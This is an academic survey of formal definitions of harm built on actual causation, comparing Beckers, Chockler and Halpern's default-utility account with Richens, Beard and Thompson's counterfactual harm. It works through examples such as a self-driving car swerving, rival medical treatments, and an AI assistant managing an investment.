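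An officer who orders a shooting seems to cause the death. The case of an officer who refrains has the same structure, but it is much less plausible that this officer causes the death. Using a single variable for *which* soldier shoots does not solve the problem, because the victim dies whatever its value, so neither decision counts as a cause. Halpern finds the same sensitivity to the choice of variables in a story about a railway engineer who switches a train between two tracks that both lead to the station. Switching the train counts as a cause of its arrival if the model has a separate variable for each track, but not if it has one variable for the track taken.

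Halpern and Hitchcock give a case even closer to Batman's. Two bodyguards want to appear to have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in their client's drink, and the other adds poison only after that. The client survives. If we hold fixed that the drink contains poison and remove the antidote, the client dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people disagree, because the poison would not have been added without the antidote.

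| | Heart attack | Order to shoot | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Batman dies | The victim dies | The client survives |
| What would otherwise have produced it | The cannonball | The spy's shot | The absence of poison |
| Fact held fixed | The cannonball does not kill him | The spy does not shoot | The drink contains poison |
| Is it intuitively a cause? | Yes | Yes | Most people think not |

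In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causation must involve more than the equations, and added a theory of defaults. To develop this, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. When we test a candidate cause, we imagine a situation in which it is absent and the effect does not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock count this as evidence of causation only if that situation is at least as normal as the actual one. To test the antidote, we have to imagine that the second bodyguard poisons the drink even though the first has added no antidote. That contradicts the bodyguards' plan, so it is arguably less normal than what happened, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

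A normality ranking can also distinguish between the officer's two decisions. If ordering a killing is abnormal, then the alternative to giving the order is more normal than what happened, while the alternative to withholding it is less normal. Giving the order can then be a cause even though withholding it is not.

But the ranking must not exclude the heart attack as a cause. To show that it was one, we imagined a cannonball fired at a healthy man that fails to kill him. This seems more normal than the actual situation if we consider how men of Batman's age usually spend the day, but less normal if we consider what cannonballs usually do. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which considerations should determine the ranking, so their method can represent either answer but does not determine which is correct.

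Halpern and Hitchcock see this flexibility as an advantage, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about causes. In their variant of the unwatered plants, the weather is hot and dry, a neighbour fails to water the flowers, and they die. Both the weather and the neighbour's failure pass the but-for test, yet some philosophers hold that only the weather caused the flowers to die. Halpern and Hitchcock can attribute the disagreement to different views about what is normal. They also make causation a matter of degree, so that one event can be more of a cause than another. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, we might rank watering as normal and count the failure as a stronger cause.

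If the ranking reflects what people ought to do, then whether someone caused an injury, and so whether they harmed anyone, depends partly on whether they acted wrongly. This is a problem for a definition of harm because one of Bradley's tests was that such a definition should not presuppose that harming is wrong. A ranking based only on what usually happens would avoid this, but it might not separate the officer's decisions, since orders to shoot are routine in some wars. Beckers and colleagues set the problem aside because it affects causation in general. That is a fair way to divide the work, but any definition of harm that relies on their definition of causation has the same problem.

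### Causation without causal models or determinism

Halpern and Pass extend the definition beyond causal models. In their version, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some other true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also satisfy a minimality condition like AC3. This is the but-for test with C held fixed, and it works with any theory of counterfactuals, including the possible-worlds theories of Stalnaker and Lewis. It also allows causes that a standard causal model cannot express, such as "one or other of these things happened". Halpern and Pass prove that, with suitable limits on C, their definition agrees with the modified definition wherever both apply.

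The limits are necessary because, without them, anything that happened would be a cause of anything else that happened. For example, let C be the statement "Fred Astaire danced or Batman survived", which is true because Astaire danced. If Astaire had not danced and C had still been true, Batman would have survived, so Astaire's dancing would be a cause of Batman's death.

Halpern and Pass also describe a case in which the possible-worlds version may do better. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. The modified definition counts his running away as a cause, because he could have entered the right code. If we use possible worlds and restrict C to simple statements of fact, running away is a cause if Bob knew the code and would have entered it, but not if he would have guessed wrongly. But with a one-digit code,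 they think the modified definition arguably gives the better answer. The contrastive form at least makes the alternative explicit, since the claim is that Bob's running away *rather than entering the correct code* caused the explosion. We still have to decide whether that alternative belongs in the model, much as we had to decide whether you harm a stranger by not giving them everything you own.

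Possible worlds also allow "backtracking", in which supposing that an event did not happen changes our view of what came before it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If the closest world in which Billy does not throw has neither child throwing, his throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking. Halpern and Pass can rule this out by including the original background conditions in C.

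Another extension gives up determinism. In a standard causal model, the context and the equations fix exactly one outcome. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allows an equation to give several possible values. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses these models to give a new definition of actual causation. We simplify the model by removing some dependences between variables, and leave open whatever they would have determined. An event is an actual cause if, in some permitted simplification, the effect *might* not have happened without it.

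For Batman, we can remove the dependence of D on K. He still dies if his heart stops, but if it does not, he may live or die. He might have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack is a cause. All the permitted simplifications that affect the cannonball remove its connection to his death, so the cannonball is not a cause. Beckers motivates the definition by how we use causal claims to work out which model is true, not by its verdicts on examples. Its verdicts are still almost identical to those of his 2021 definition.

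Work on nondeterministic settings continues. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) uses a logic of actions instead of structural equations. Its objection to Beckers's models is that it is unclear how they could represent some features of changing situations. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) addresses probability in these settings.

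Nondeterministic models may help with Wingårdh's mugging victim, who might have fared better without the mugging but would not definitely have done so. Beckers's definition requires only that she might have. But such a weak requirement also makes it easy for an event to count as a cause. In one of his examples, a patient can have either of two treatments, each of which sometimes works, and does not recover after receiving the usual one. The patient might have recovered with the other treatment, so choosing the usual one counts as a cause of their remaining ill, even if the other had only a tiny chance of success. A definition of harm based on this notion of cause would need a further condition to avoid counting every unlucky choice of treatment as harmful.

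## A definition from actual causation and a default utility

An event can cause someone's condition without harming them, as when a surgeon's work causes a patient to be alive. Beckers and colleagues therefore add well-being to the causal model and count an event as harmful only if the outcome it causes is worse than a threshold fixed in advance and worse than some other outcome that the event prevented.

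### The three clauses

Their models contain a variable O for the outcome, with one value for each way things could turn out for the person. A utility function u gives each outcome a number from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the default utility d is a threshold on the same scale. The utilities are normally the person's own, but the definition does not require this. For example, we might use a parent's view of what is good for their child when deciding whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream.

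Outcomes often have several components, such as whether a patient survives and whether she is in pain. Beckers and colleagues combine these in the single variable O and allow interventions only on the complete outcome, so that the effect of one component on another does not influence the verdict.

Suppose that X = x happened and the outcome was o. The event harms the person if there is an alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

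- **H1.** u(o) < d. The person ends up below the default utility.
- **H2.** There is an outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′), and X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′.

The event *strictly* harms the person if the same alternative also meets a third condition:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed if X had been x′ and everything else had run its course.

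The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because Halpern's definition of causation lets us hold other variables at their actual values when we find o′, but we hold nothing fixed when we find o″.

H1 separates harming someone from merely failing to make them better off. H2 formalizes Bontly's contrastive account, but o′ is a complete outcome that stays fixed, which rules out the shifting contrasts that caused problems for his version. H3 accommodates the view that an event does no harm if it spares someone a worse fate. Intuitions differ on this, so Beckers and colleagues define harm both with and without H3.

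For Batman's heart attack, let death have utility 0, life have utility 1, and the default utility be 1. Batman is dead, so H1 holds. The heart attack caused him to be dead rather than alive, as we saw by holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, so H2 holds. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so u(o″) is also 0. H3 allows ties, so the heart attack counts as a strict harm. The cannonball did not cause his death and does not harm anyone.

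Beckers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a military drone that must choose whether to bomb a camp. The camp may belong to refugees or to rebels who are about to massacre them. The drone bombs the camp, and it turns out to be the refugees'. The bombing harms the refugees even though the rebels would have killed them all anyway.

### Golf clubs and tips

Let G be 1 if Batman gives Robin the golf clubs, and let O be 1 if Robin gets them, so that O = G. In fact both are 0. Setting G to 1 would have left Robin better off, so H2 and H3 hold. H1 requires Robin to be below the default. Beckers and colleagues set the default at the utility of having no clubs, because nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect any. H1 therefore fails, and Batman does no harm.

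In another version of the example, Batman is a professional golfer and Robin has been his caddy for years. Batman has bought Robin clubs at the start of every season. The default is now plausibly Robin's utility from getting the clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them.

Their more realistic example is a customer who considers leaving a tip but keeps the money. The equations are the same as in the golf clubs example, and the utilities can be too.

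| Who goes without | Default | Below the default? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, in the original story | No clubs | No | No |
| Robin, as Batman's caddy | Clubs | Yes | Yes |
| A waiter in the United States | A tip | Yes | Yes |
| A waiter in a European country where people do not expect tips | No tip | No | No |

Any definition that used only the equations, the context and the utilities would give the same verdict in all four rows. If the verdicts should differ, the definition needs another input, which here is the default utility.

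This approach avoids several of the earlier difficulties with failing to benefit. Forgetting to treat a patient is one value of a variable, so we need not decide whether omissions are events. If the default is that the patient keeps his leg, the forgetful doctor harms him. If the default is that Jimmy gets no gift, Clark does not harm him by failing to give him $1,000. And when Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs instead of an excellent one, Robin is still above the default, so the gift does not harm him.

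However, Beckers and colleagues let the default vary only with the context, so within one context the same default applies to every event we assess. Suppose a retired surgeon visiting the ward also notices the patient's infection, could easily treat it, and walks on. The patient would have kept his leg if either the doctor or the visitor had treated him. Both omissions therefore meet H2 with the same outcome, and H1 holds either for both or for neither. Many people would say that the doctor harmed the patient and the visitor only failed to help him. To get that result, we would have to leave the visitor's option out of the model or add something like Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of what is normal.

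### Pills and tear gas

Sometimes nothing anyone could have done would have brought a person up to the default. Suppose the default is full health and an operation can only prolong a patient's life. Even if the operation succeeds, she is below the default, and the operation caused her present condition. A definition that required only these two things would count the operation as harmful. H2 prevents this, because she would have died without the operation.

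The example of Barney's pills shows that H2 is also necessary when the person could have reached the default. Let A and B be 1 if he takes the corresponding pill. O is 2 if he takes both pills and is fully cured, 1 if he takes only pill A and is partially cured, and 0 otherwise. Beckers and colleagues assume that he considers pill B only if he has not taken pill A, so B = ¬A. The default is the utility of a full cure.

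| | A | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No pill A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No pill A, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pill B as well as pill A | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Barney is only partially cured, so H1 holds. But the only alternative to taking pill A is not taking it, and then he stays ill whether or not we hold B fixed. No better outcome is available as o′, so taking pill A does not harm him. We don't consider the full cure, because we change whether he takes pill A and calculate the result instead of looking for the closest world without a partial cure.

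Beckers and colleagues discuss only pill A, but their equations can also be used to assess pill B. If Barney had taken pill B, he would have recovered fully (last row). He is below the default, *not* taking pill B caused him to be partially rather than fully cured, and taking it would have led to nothing worse. Not taking pill B therefore strictly harms him. This seems right, since the omission prevented his full recovery, even though he acted on a false belief and nobody may be to blame. If the default were lower, such as a partial cure, the omission would not harm him.

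The two verdicts also show that an event can cause something harmful without being harmful itself. In this model, taking pill A causes Barney not to take pill B, and not taking pill B harms him. Yet taking pill A does not harm him, because pill B would have been useless without pill A.

In the story of the Joker and the Riddler, let O be the number of Batman's eyes with tear gas in them, and let the default be the utility of having gas in neither. If the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler still would not have sprayed, and O would have been 0. The Joker's spraying therefore strictly harms Batman. We don't have to imagine Batman without gas in exactly one eye, as we do under the causal-counterfactual account. The Riddler's decision not to spray is harmless, because the alternative was gas in both eyes.

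A simpler tear gas story has the same structure as Bobby Knight's choking of Phil. The Joker sprays one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could have left Batman alone. The variable for his action has three values, and the definition allows any of them as x′. If we choose leaving Batman alone, all three clauses hold. In the same way, Knight strictly harms Phil because he could have left him alone, even though he would otherwise have dismembered him. Allowing every available alternative would normally mean that anyone who did less than the best they could for another person harmed them, but H1 limits harm to cases where that person ends up below the default.

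### The car and the fence

The self-driving car is a case where harm and strict harm differ. Let C be 1 if there is a stationary vehicle ahead, F be 1 if the system steers towards the fence, FH be 1 if the car hits the fence, and CH be 1 if it hits the vehicle. The manufacturer has given the system only two options when there are less than ten seconds left, which are to steer into the fence or to do nothing. Beckers and colleagues use these equations:

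- F = C, so the system steers towards the fence only because of the vehicle
- FH = F
- CH = C ∧ ¬FH, so hitting the fence prevents the collision
- O = 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the vehicle, and 1 if it hits neither

The utility of each outcome is simply the value of O, and the default is 1, which means that Bob is uninjured.

| | F | FH | CH | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
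| The system does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The system does nothing, CH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default of 1. The car did not in fact hit the vehicle, so we may hold CH at 0. Bob is then uninjured in the third row, so steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused him to be mildly injured rather than uninjured, and H2 holds. But for H3, we use the second row, where nothing is held fixed and Bob's utility is 0. Since 0.5 is greater than 0, H3 fails, so the system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

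The manufacturer can add that doing nothing would have been a strict harm. More generally, when an event harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have been a strict harm, at least when the event is the value of a single variable. Because H3 fails for the event, the person would have been even worse off under the alternative, and so further below the default. Switching from the alternative back to what actually happened would have improved things, so all three clauses hold for the alternative. Beckers and colleagues conclude that someone in the manufacturer's position can reasonably admit the harm and claim that it was justified.

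Bob thinks the system should have warned him. To represent his view, we give F a third value, 2, for alerting the driver. If Bob is right that he could have swerved round the vehicle and back into his lane, setting F to 2 gives O = 1. With the warning as x′, H3 requires only that 0.5 ≤ 1, so the system has strictly harmed him.

Adding a warning to the system's options does not by itself prove Bob's case. If Bob would have reacted too slowly, the collision would have happened despite the warning, O would have been 0, and H3 would fail for this alternative too. The two sides may therefore disagree about whether a warning belongs among the system's options, or about what Bob could have done in eight seconds, which tests of drivers could help to settle. Beckers and colleagues say that their analysis shows where the two sides disagree and is not meant to resolve the disagreement.

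A manufacturer can't avoid a verdict of strict harm just by building a system without the safer option, because the decision to leave out the warning is also an event. We can add a variable for that decision and ask whether it strictly harmed Bob. If the system would otherwise have warned him in time, the decision did strictly harm him, even though the system itself did the best it could with the options it had.

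### A rescue that breaks an arm

Beckers and colleagues use Shiffrin's example of a drowning woman as a case where whether an act counts as harm depends on both the available options and the default utility. In their first model, the rescuer, Veronica, either pulls the woman, Betty, out of the river by the arm, breaking it, or leaves her there, and Betty is either saved or drowned. Leaving her is the only alternative and leads to a worse outcome, so the rescue doesn't harm Betty, whatever the default utility is.

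Shiffrin and Klocksiem both think Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm. If we add this option, H2 holds, and the verdict then depends on the default utility.

| Options in the model | Default | Does the rescue harm Betty? |
|---|---|---|
| Break her arm, or leave her | Any | No |
| Also a rescue without injury | Rescued uninjured | Yes, strictly |
| Also a rescue without injury | Drowned | No |

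Beckers and colleagues find the low default in the last row quite defensible, because Betty presumably cares only about getting out alive. But if drowning is the default, nothing that happens to Betty in the river can harm her unless it is worse than drowning. If Veronica had also broken Betty's other arm out of spite, that would not have been a harm either. A default of being rescued uninjured avoids this, but it counts an ordinary accidental injury as a strict harm whenever a more skilful rescue was possible.

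The first row is also less secure than it looks. Veronica's rescue has much the same structure as the car's swerve, since both cause a lesser injury and prevent a greater one. For the car, Beckers and colleagues include a separate variable for the collision and an outcome in which Bob is uninjured, although neither of the system's two options would have produced that outcome. Suppose we treat the river the same way, with a variable for whether it drowns Betty and an outcome in which she is unhurt. The river did not drown her, so we can hold that fixed and remove the rescue. She is then unhurt, perhaps because she drifts ashore. When the default is being unhurt, the rescue now harms her, though not strictly, even if no gentler rescue was possible.

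This affects how often H3 is needed. Harm and strict harm differ only if there are at least three possible outcomes and the actual one is worse than o′ but better than o″. Beckers and colleagues say that this is quite rare, and their later paper on amounts of harm, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022), leaves H3 out for simplicity. But an operation that removes an inflamed appendix and leaves a scar also meets the conditions, if the default is perfect health and the model has a variable for whether the appendix bursts. We hold fixed that it did not burst, take away the operation, and get a healthy patient with no scar. Much of ordinary medicine has this form. Calling such operations harmful is tolerable if "harm" means something like *pro tanto* harm, but we need H3 to judge the patient's situation overall.

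### Choosing between two children

H3 also brings the definition close to the counterfactual comparative account. Suppose the person is below the default, and consider a single alternative x′. The counterfactual account and strict harm both count the event as harmful if the person would have been better off under x′, and neither does if they would have been worse off. The two can differ only if the person would have been equally well off. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson likewise describe strict harm as essentially their own definition, except that strict harm considers every possible default action and adds the default utility as a cut-off.

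A tie can arise when the same outcome would have happened anyway, as with Batman's death, or when a different but equally bad outcome would have happened. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a case named after William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A parent has to choose which of two children will live, and the other will die. Losing either child would be equally bad for the parent, losing both would be worse, and the default is that both live.

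Let X be the number of the child the parent chooses to save. Let L₁ be 1 if the first child lives, and L₂ be 1 if the second child lives. The parent chooses the first child.

| | L₁ | L₂ | How the parent fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, what happened | 1 | 0 | Below the default |
| X = 2 | 0 | 1 | Equally far below it |
| X = 2, L₁ held at 1 | 1 | 1 | At the default |

Choosing the second child would have left the parent no better off, so there is no harm under the counterfactual account. But the first child lived. If we hold that fixed and switch the choice, both children live. The choice therefore caused a worse outcome rather than a better one, and H2 holds. H3 holds because of the tie. Choosing the first child strictly harms the parent, and by the same reasoning so does choosing the second.

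The third row is doubtful under the paper's own rule, which allows interventions only on complete outcomes. Each outcome here is a combination of which children live, so holding L₁ at 1 while L₂ changes looks like an intervention on half of an outcome. One could defend the row by treating L₁ and L₂ as separate variables that determine O, just as FH and CH determine Bob's injuries. But a modeller could treat the components of any outcome this way, and the rule would then exclude nothing. If we follow the rule strictly and use only X and O, switching the choice gives an equally bad outcome, so H2 fails and there is no harm.

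We can recover the verdict with variables that are clearly not parts of the outcome. Suppose a guard takes away whichever child the parent does not choose. The parent chose the first child, so the guard did not take that child. If we hold that fixed and let the parent choose the second, the guard takes neither child, and both live. This respects the rule, but the verdict then depends on whether the model includes the guard's actions or only their results.

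The verdict itself is also hard to accept. Whoever forces the choice on the parent clearly harms them, and the definition gives this result if we add a variable for that person's action. It is less clear that the parent's own decision is a further harm when every decision would have been one. The verdict would also change if losing the first child had been even slightly worse for the parent than losing the second, because H3 would then fail and choosing the first child would no longer be a strict harm.

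### The cost of checking for harm

In every case so far, someone had to find the right variables to hold fixed. The case of Batman's heart attack has three candidates besides the heart attack and the death, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets. With 40 candidates, there would be more than a trillion.

Deciding whether a single variable is a cause is in the class NP, which means that we can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is *yes*. Here the proof names the alternative and the variables to hold fixed, and we only have to solve the equations to check it. Halpern proved that this problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP. When the candidate cause consists of several variables, we also have to rule out every smaller cause. The problem is then complete for the class DP, whose problems combine an NP question with a question whose *no* answers are quick to check.

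In the conference version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues noted that deciding whether an event harmed someone is at least as hard as deciding actual causation. To test whether X caused some event, we can add an outcome variable that gives a person utility 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, and set the default utility to 1. X then harmed the person exactly when it caused the event, so a quick method for detecting harm would also detect causation quickly. In the current version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding harm is also no harder than deciding causation, since deciding harm and deciding strict harm are both DP-complete.

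These problems are likely to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues do not expect this to be a major obstacle, because many models that matter have few variables, and policies that apply to many people often affect them in similar ways. The problem also becomes much easier when the but-for test is enough, because no search for variables to hold fixed is needed. A legal dispute about one crash probably involves few variables. A system choosing between actions in real time may not be able to keep its model small enough without leaving out variables, such as CH, on which the verdict depends.

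### Is a disputed default a feature?

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it and see this as an advantage, because the definition can then represent real disagreements about harm. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms the patient, and Beckers and colleagues attribute this to different defaults.

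People may also disagree about the patient's well-being, specifically about whether living on in pain would have been worse for the patient than dying. If it would have been worse, and it was the only alternative, H3 fails and no default can make the euthanasia a strict harm.

The example suggests that the choice of default has a limited effect on what counts as harm. The default appears only in H1, so raising it can add harms only among events that already meet H2, and lowering it can only remove harms. No default makes the cannonball harmful to Batman or pill A harmful to Barney. Someone who considers either one harmful has to dispute the equations or the utilities.

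Within that limit, the default can determine whether an act counts as harm. Norcross imagines someone who walks in on a sadistic experiment and gets control of a hundred buttons. If she presses none, a victim will suffer the greatest possible agony. Button 99 makes the agony slightly less, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. She presses 99. Norcross thinks she clearly does not benefit the victim, and that if any act harms, this one does. Ben Eggleston disputes this in *Some Acts Really Harm*. If the default is freedom from pain, pressing 99 is a strict harm, since she could have pressed 0. If the default is the agony the victim was about to suffer, pressing 99 is harmless. The definition can represent both positions exactly, but the two philosophers disagree about which default to use.

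Eggleston thinks that for many purposes, including tort law, we need a definite answer to whether an act harmed someone. Norcross holds that the answer depends on which alternative to the act is relevant in the conversation. For example, a will that leaves a man half of his father's estate harms him if we are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, but benefits him if we are discussing how little he deserves. Eggleston objects that someone could then truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act was not harmful."

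Beckers and colleagues need not accept this consequence, because the default for an American waiter can depend on how waiters in America earn their living, which is the same whoever is talking about him. But they also say they do not expect a unique correct model. If two people can choose different defaults for the same waiter without either being mistaken, Eggleston's objection applies to them as well. Otherwise, we need to know what makes a default correct.

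Their examples suggest two ways to set the default. The American waiter almost always gets a tip, which is a fact about what usually happens. Robin, in the original story, is not *entitled* to expect golf clubs, which sounds like a claim about what he is due. The two can conflict if the customers at one restaurant never tip. A default based on what usually happens there implies that they do the waiters no harm by not tipping. A default based on what people are due avoids this, but brings back the circularity in Raz's definition. *Quantifying Harm* leaves what determines the default to future empirical and philosophical work.

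A court or regulator may only need someone with authority to set the default before anyone is hurt. For example, a regulator could announce that the default for people in self-driving cars is to arrive uninjured. Bob and the manufacturer could then no longer dispute H1, and Bob would have suffered harm in either side's model. They would still disagree about whether it was strict harm, because that depends on whether the system could have warned him and whether he would have reacted in time.

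## A definition from a default action

The definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson in *Counterfactual harm* also needs a default, but the default is an action rather than a level of well-being. They modify the counterfactual comparative account by asking how the same person would have fared if the agent had taken a specified default action, rather than what would have happened without the event. The default might be a placebo when we measure the harm from a medicine, or the treatment doctors normally give when we measure the harm from a medical error.

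The counterfactual account did not specify what would have replaced the surgeon's operation on Monday. Choosing a default action specifies the replacement, but not how the patient would have responded to it. The definition uses probabilities to represent that uncertainty.

### The expected shortfall

Let a be the action the agent took and ā the default action. Let x stand for known facts that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history, and let y be the outcome. U is the person's utility, which may depend on all of these. The harm is

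h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced.

- P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y′ for this person, given what actually happened. To find it, we use the actual outcome to work out which hidden factors, such as an allergy, the person is likely to have. We then set the action to ā, leave the hidden factors alone and solve the model again.
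- U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y) is how much better off the person would have been.
- Taking the maximum of 0 and this difference means that we count 0 whenever the person would have been worse off. Otherwise, a chance that the default would have gone badly could cancel out a chance that it would have gone well.

The hidden factors make up the model's context. Halpern's definition assumes the context is known, while this one averages over all the contexts that fit what happened. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. To estimate the harm of an action before taking it, we average h over its possible outcomes.

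The averaging helps with Pitcovski and Peet's case of the woman who dies at 20, provided we can assign probabilities to her possible futures. Richens and colleagues allow the definition to cover events as well as actions, so we can take her living on as the default. Suppose that the four futures, worth 2, 4, 6 and −10, are equally probable. Her death then has an expected harm of (2 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3 and an expected benefit of 10/4 = 2.5. If we instead give the −10 future, in which she suffers freak brain damage, its minute probability and keep the other three equally likely, the harm is close to 4 and the benefit close to 0. Improbable futures no longer make the answer indeterminate, because the definition weights each future by its probability.

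### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in the paper concerns a disease that kills half of the people who have it if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, whose disease takes its usual course. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Three hidden factors, each independent of the others, determine what happens to a patient:

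- 50% of patients are robust, so they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

With treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the total. With treatment 2, only the allergic patients die, also 0.2 of the total. Both treatments therefore raise the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8, but in different ways.

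| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without it | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Survive only with it (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Survive only without it (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Die with or without it | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who would survive without the treatment but die with it. Applying the formula to one patient at a time gives the same result. When a patient dies after treatment 2, we learn that they were allergic but nothing about whether they were robust, so the probability that they would have lived without treatment is still 0.5, and the harm is also 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 was not robust and would have died anyway, so the harm is 0.

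The 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only robust patients were allergic, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients, and if only non-robust patients were, it would harm nobody. The survival rate would be 0.8 in each case, so we cannot tell which is true from a trial that records only who survives.

In the last row of the table, the patients who die after treatment 2 are allergic and not robust. The treatment kills them before the disease can, much as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball arrived. Under the formula, the treatment does not harm them, because they would also have died under the default action. Beckers and colleagues do count these deaths as harm, which is one reason they get different figures, 20% for treatment 2 and 16% for treatment 1.

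### Benefit minus harm

For both treatments, benefit minus harm equals the gain in survival over no treatment:

- Treatment 1: 0.3 − 0 = 0.3
- Treatment 2: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. If an action leaves someone better off than the default would, the whole difference counts as benefit, and if it leaves them worse off, the whole difference counts as harm. Benefit minus harm is therefore the difference in utility for each person, and averaging these differences gives the difference in expected utility.

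Someone who maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. Treatment 2 benefits an extra 10% of patients and harms an extra 10%, so such a person would rate it as highly as treatment 1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey of doctors, but the preference is understandable, because some patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived if the doctor had not treated them.

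To represent this preference, they subtract a penalty for harm from the utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. V is the ordinary utility when λ is 0. If λ is positive, the agent requires 1 + λ units of extra benefit to accept one extra unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1.

Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. They conclude that not treating patients would be preferable to treatment 2. That is right if the only aim is to minimize harm, but V also includes the good that a treatment does. Not treating scores 0.5, so treatment 2 scores higher until λ reaches 3, when a doctor requires four units of benefit for each unit of harm. Beckers and colleagues read Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl as suggesting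 a rule of this kind for precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients. Under that rule, a doctor treats a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. This is the same trade-off for cases with only two options and two outcomes.

### An assistant with Alice's money

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example from the paper, Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment as it is, and Alice's utility is her return in dollars.

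| Option | Expected return | Variance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by K, where K is at least 1 | 100K | 10,000K² | 8.33(K − 1) |
| Make the trade | 110 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 51 |

Multiplying the investment harms Alice only if the return is negative, which happens about 16% of the time. Cancelling harms her whenever she would have made more than $80.

An assistant that maximizes the investor's expected return chooses K = 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A standard way to make an assistant more cautious is to subtract λ times the variance from the expected return. With a small λ, the assistant still multiplies the investment, though by less as λ grows. Once λ passes about 0.0031, it cancels the investment. Richens and colleagues describe this assistant as reducing or cancelling the investment, but on their figures K never falls below 1.6 before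 the assistant cancels.

It never makes the trade, whatever the value of λ, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off however the market moves. The trade's score includes a penalty for all the variance in her return, but she would have faced the same variance if the assistant had done nothing.

The harm-averse assistant subtracts λ times the expected harm instead. It makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9 and otherwise chooses K = 20. It never reduces or cancels the investment, because either would lower Alice's expected return and cause some harm. This matches the idea that the assistant should be responsible for losses it causes, not those the market causes. But an assistant that requires ten times as much benefit as harm still bets twenty times Alice's stake. If she dislikes large losses, that has to be included separately in her utility function.

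### Objectives based only on outcomes

A designer might try to get the same behaviour without counterfactuals, for example by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some function of the action, the known facts and the actual outcome. Expected utility is a factual objective, and so are the rewards normally used to train AI systems, including those learned from human feedback.

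*Counterfactual harm* calls an action "strictly harmful" if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. "Needlessly harmful" is a clearer term, because Beckers and colleagues define strict harm differently. An objective is needlessly harmful in a given environment if an agent could maximize it by taking a needlessly harmful action. By Theorem 2, maximizing V is never needlessly harmful when λ is positive, because an action with less harm and at least as much utility would have a higher V.

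Theorems 3 and 4 concern changes in the environment that affect how actions lead to outcomes, such as an allergy becoming more common. The agent may retrain after the change, but its objective stays the same. Both theorems assume that the person's utility depends enough on the outcome that, for any two of the actions considered, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it does not meet this condition.

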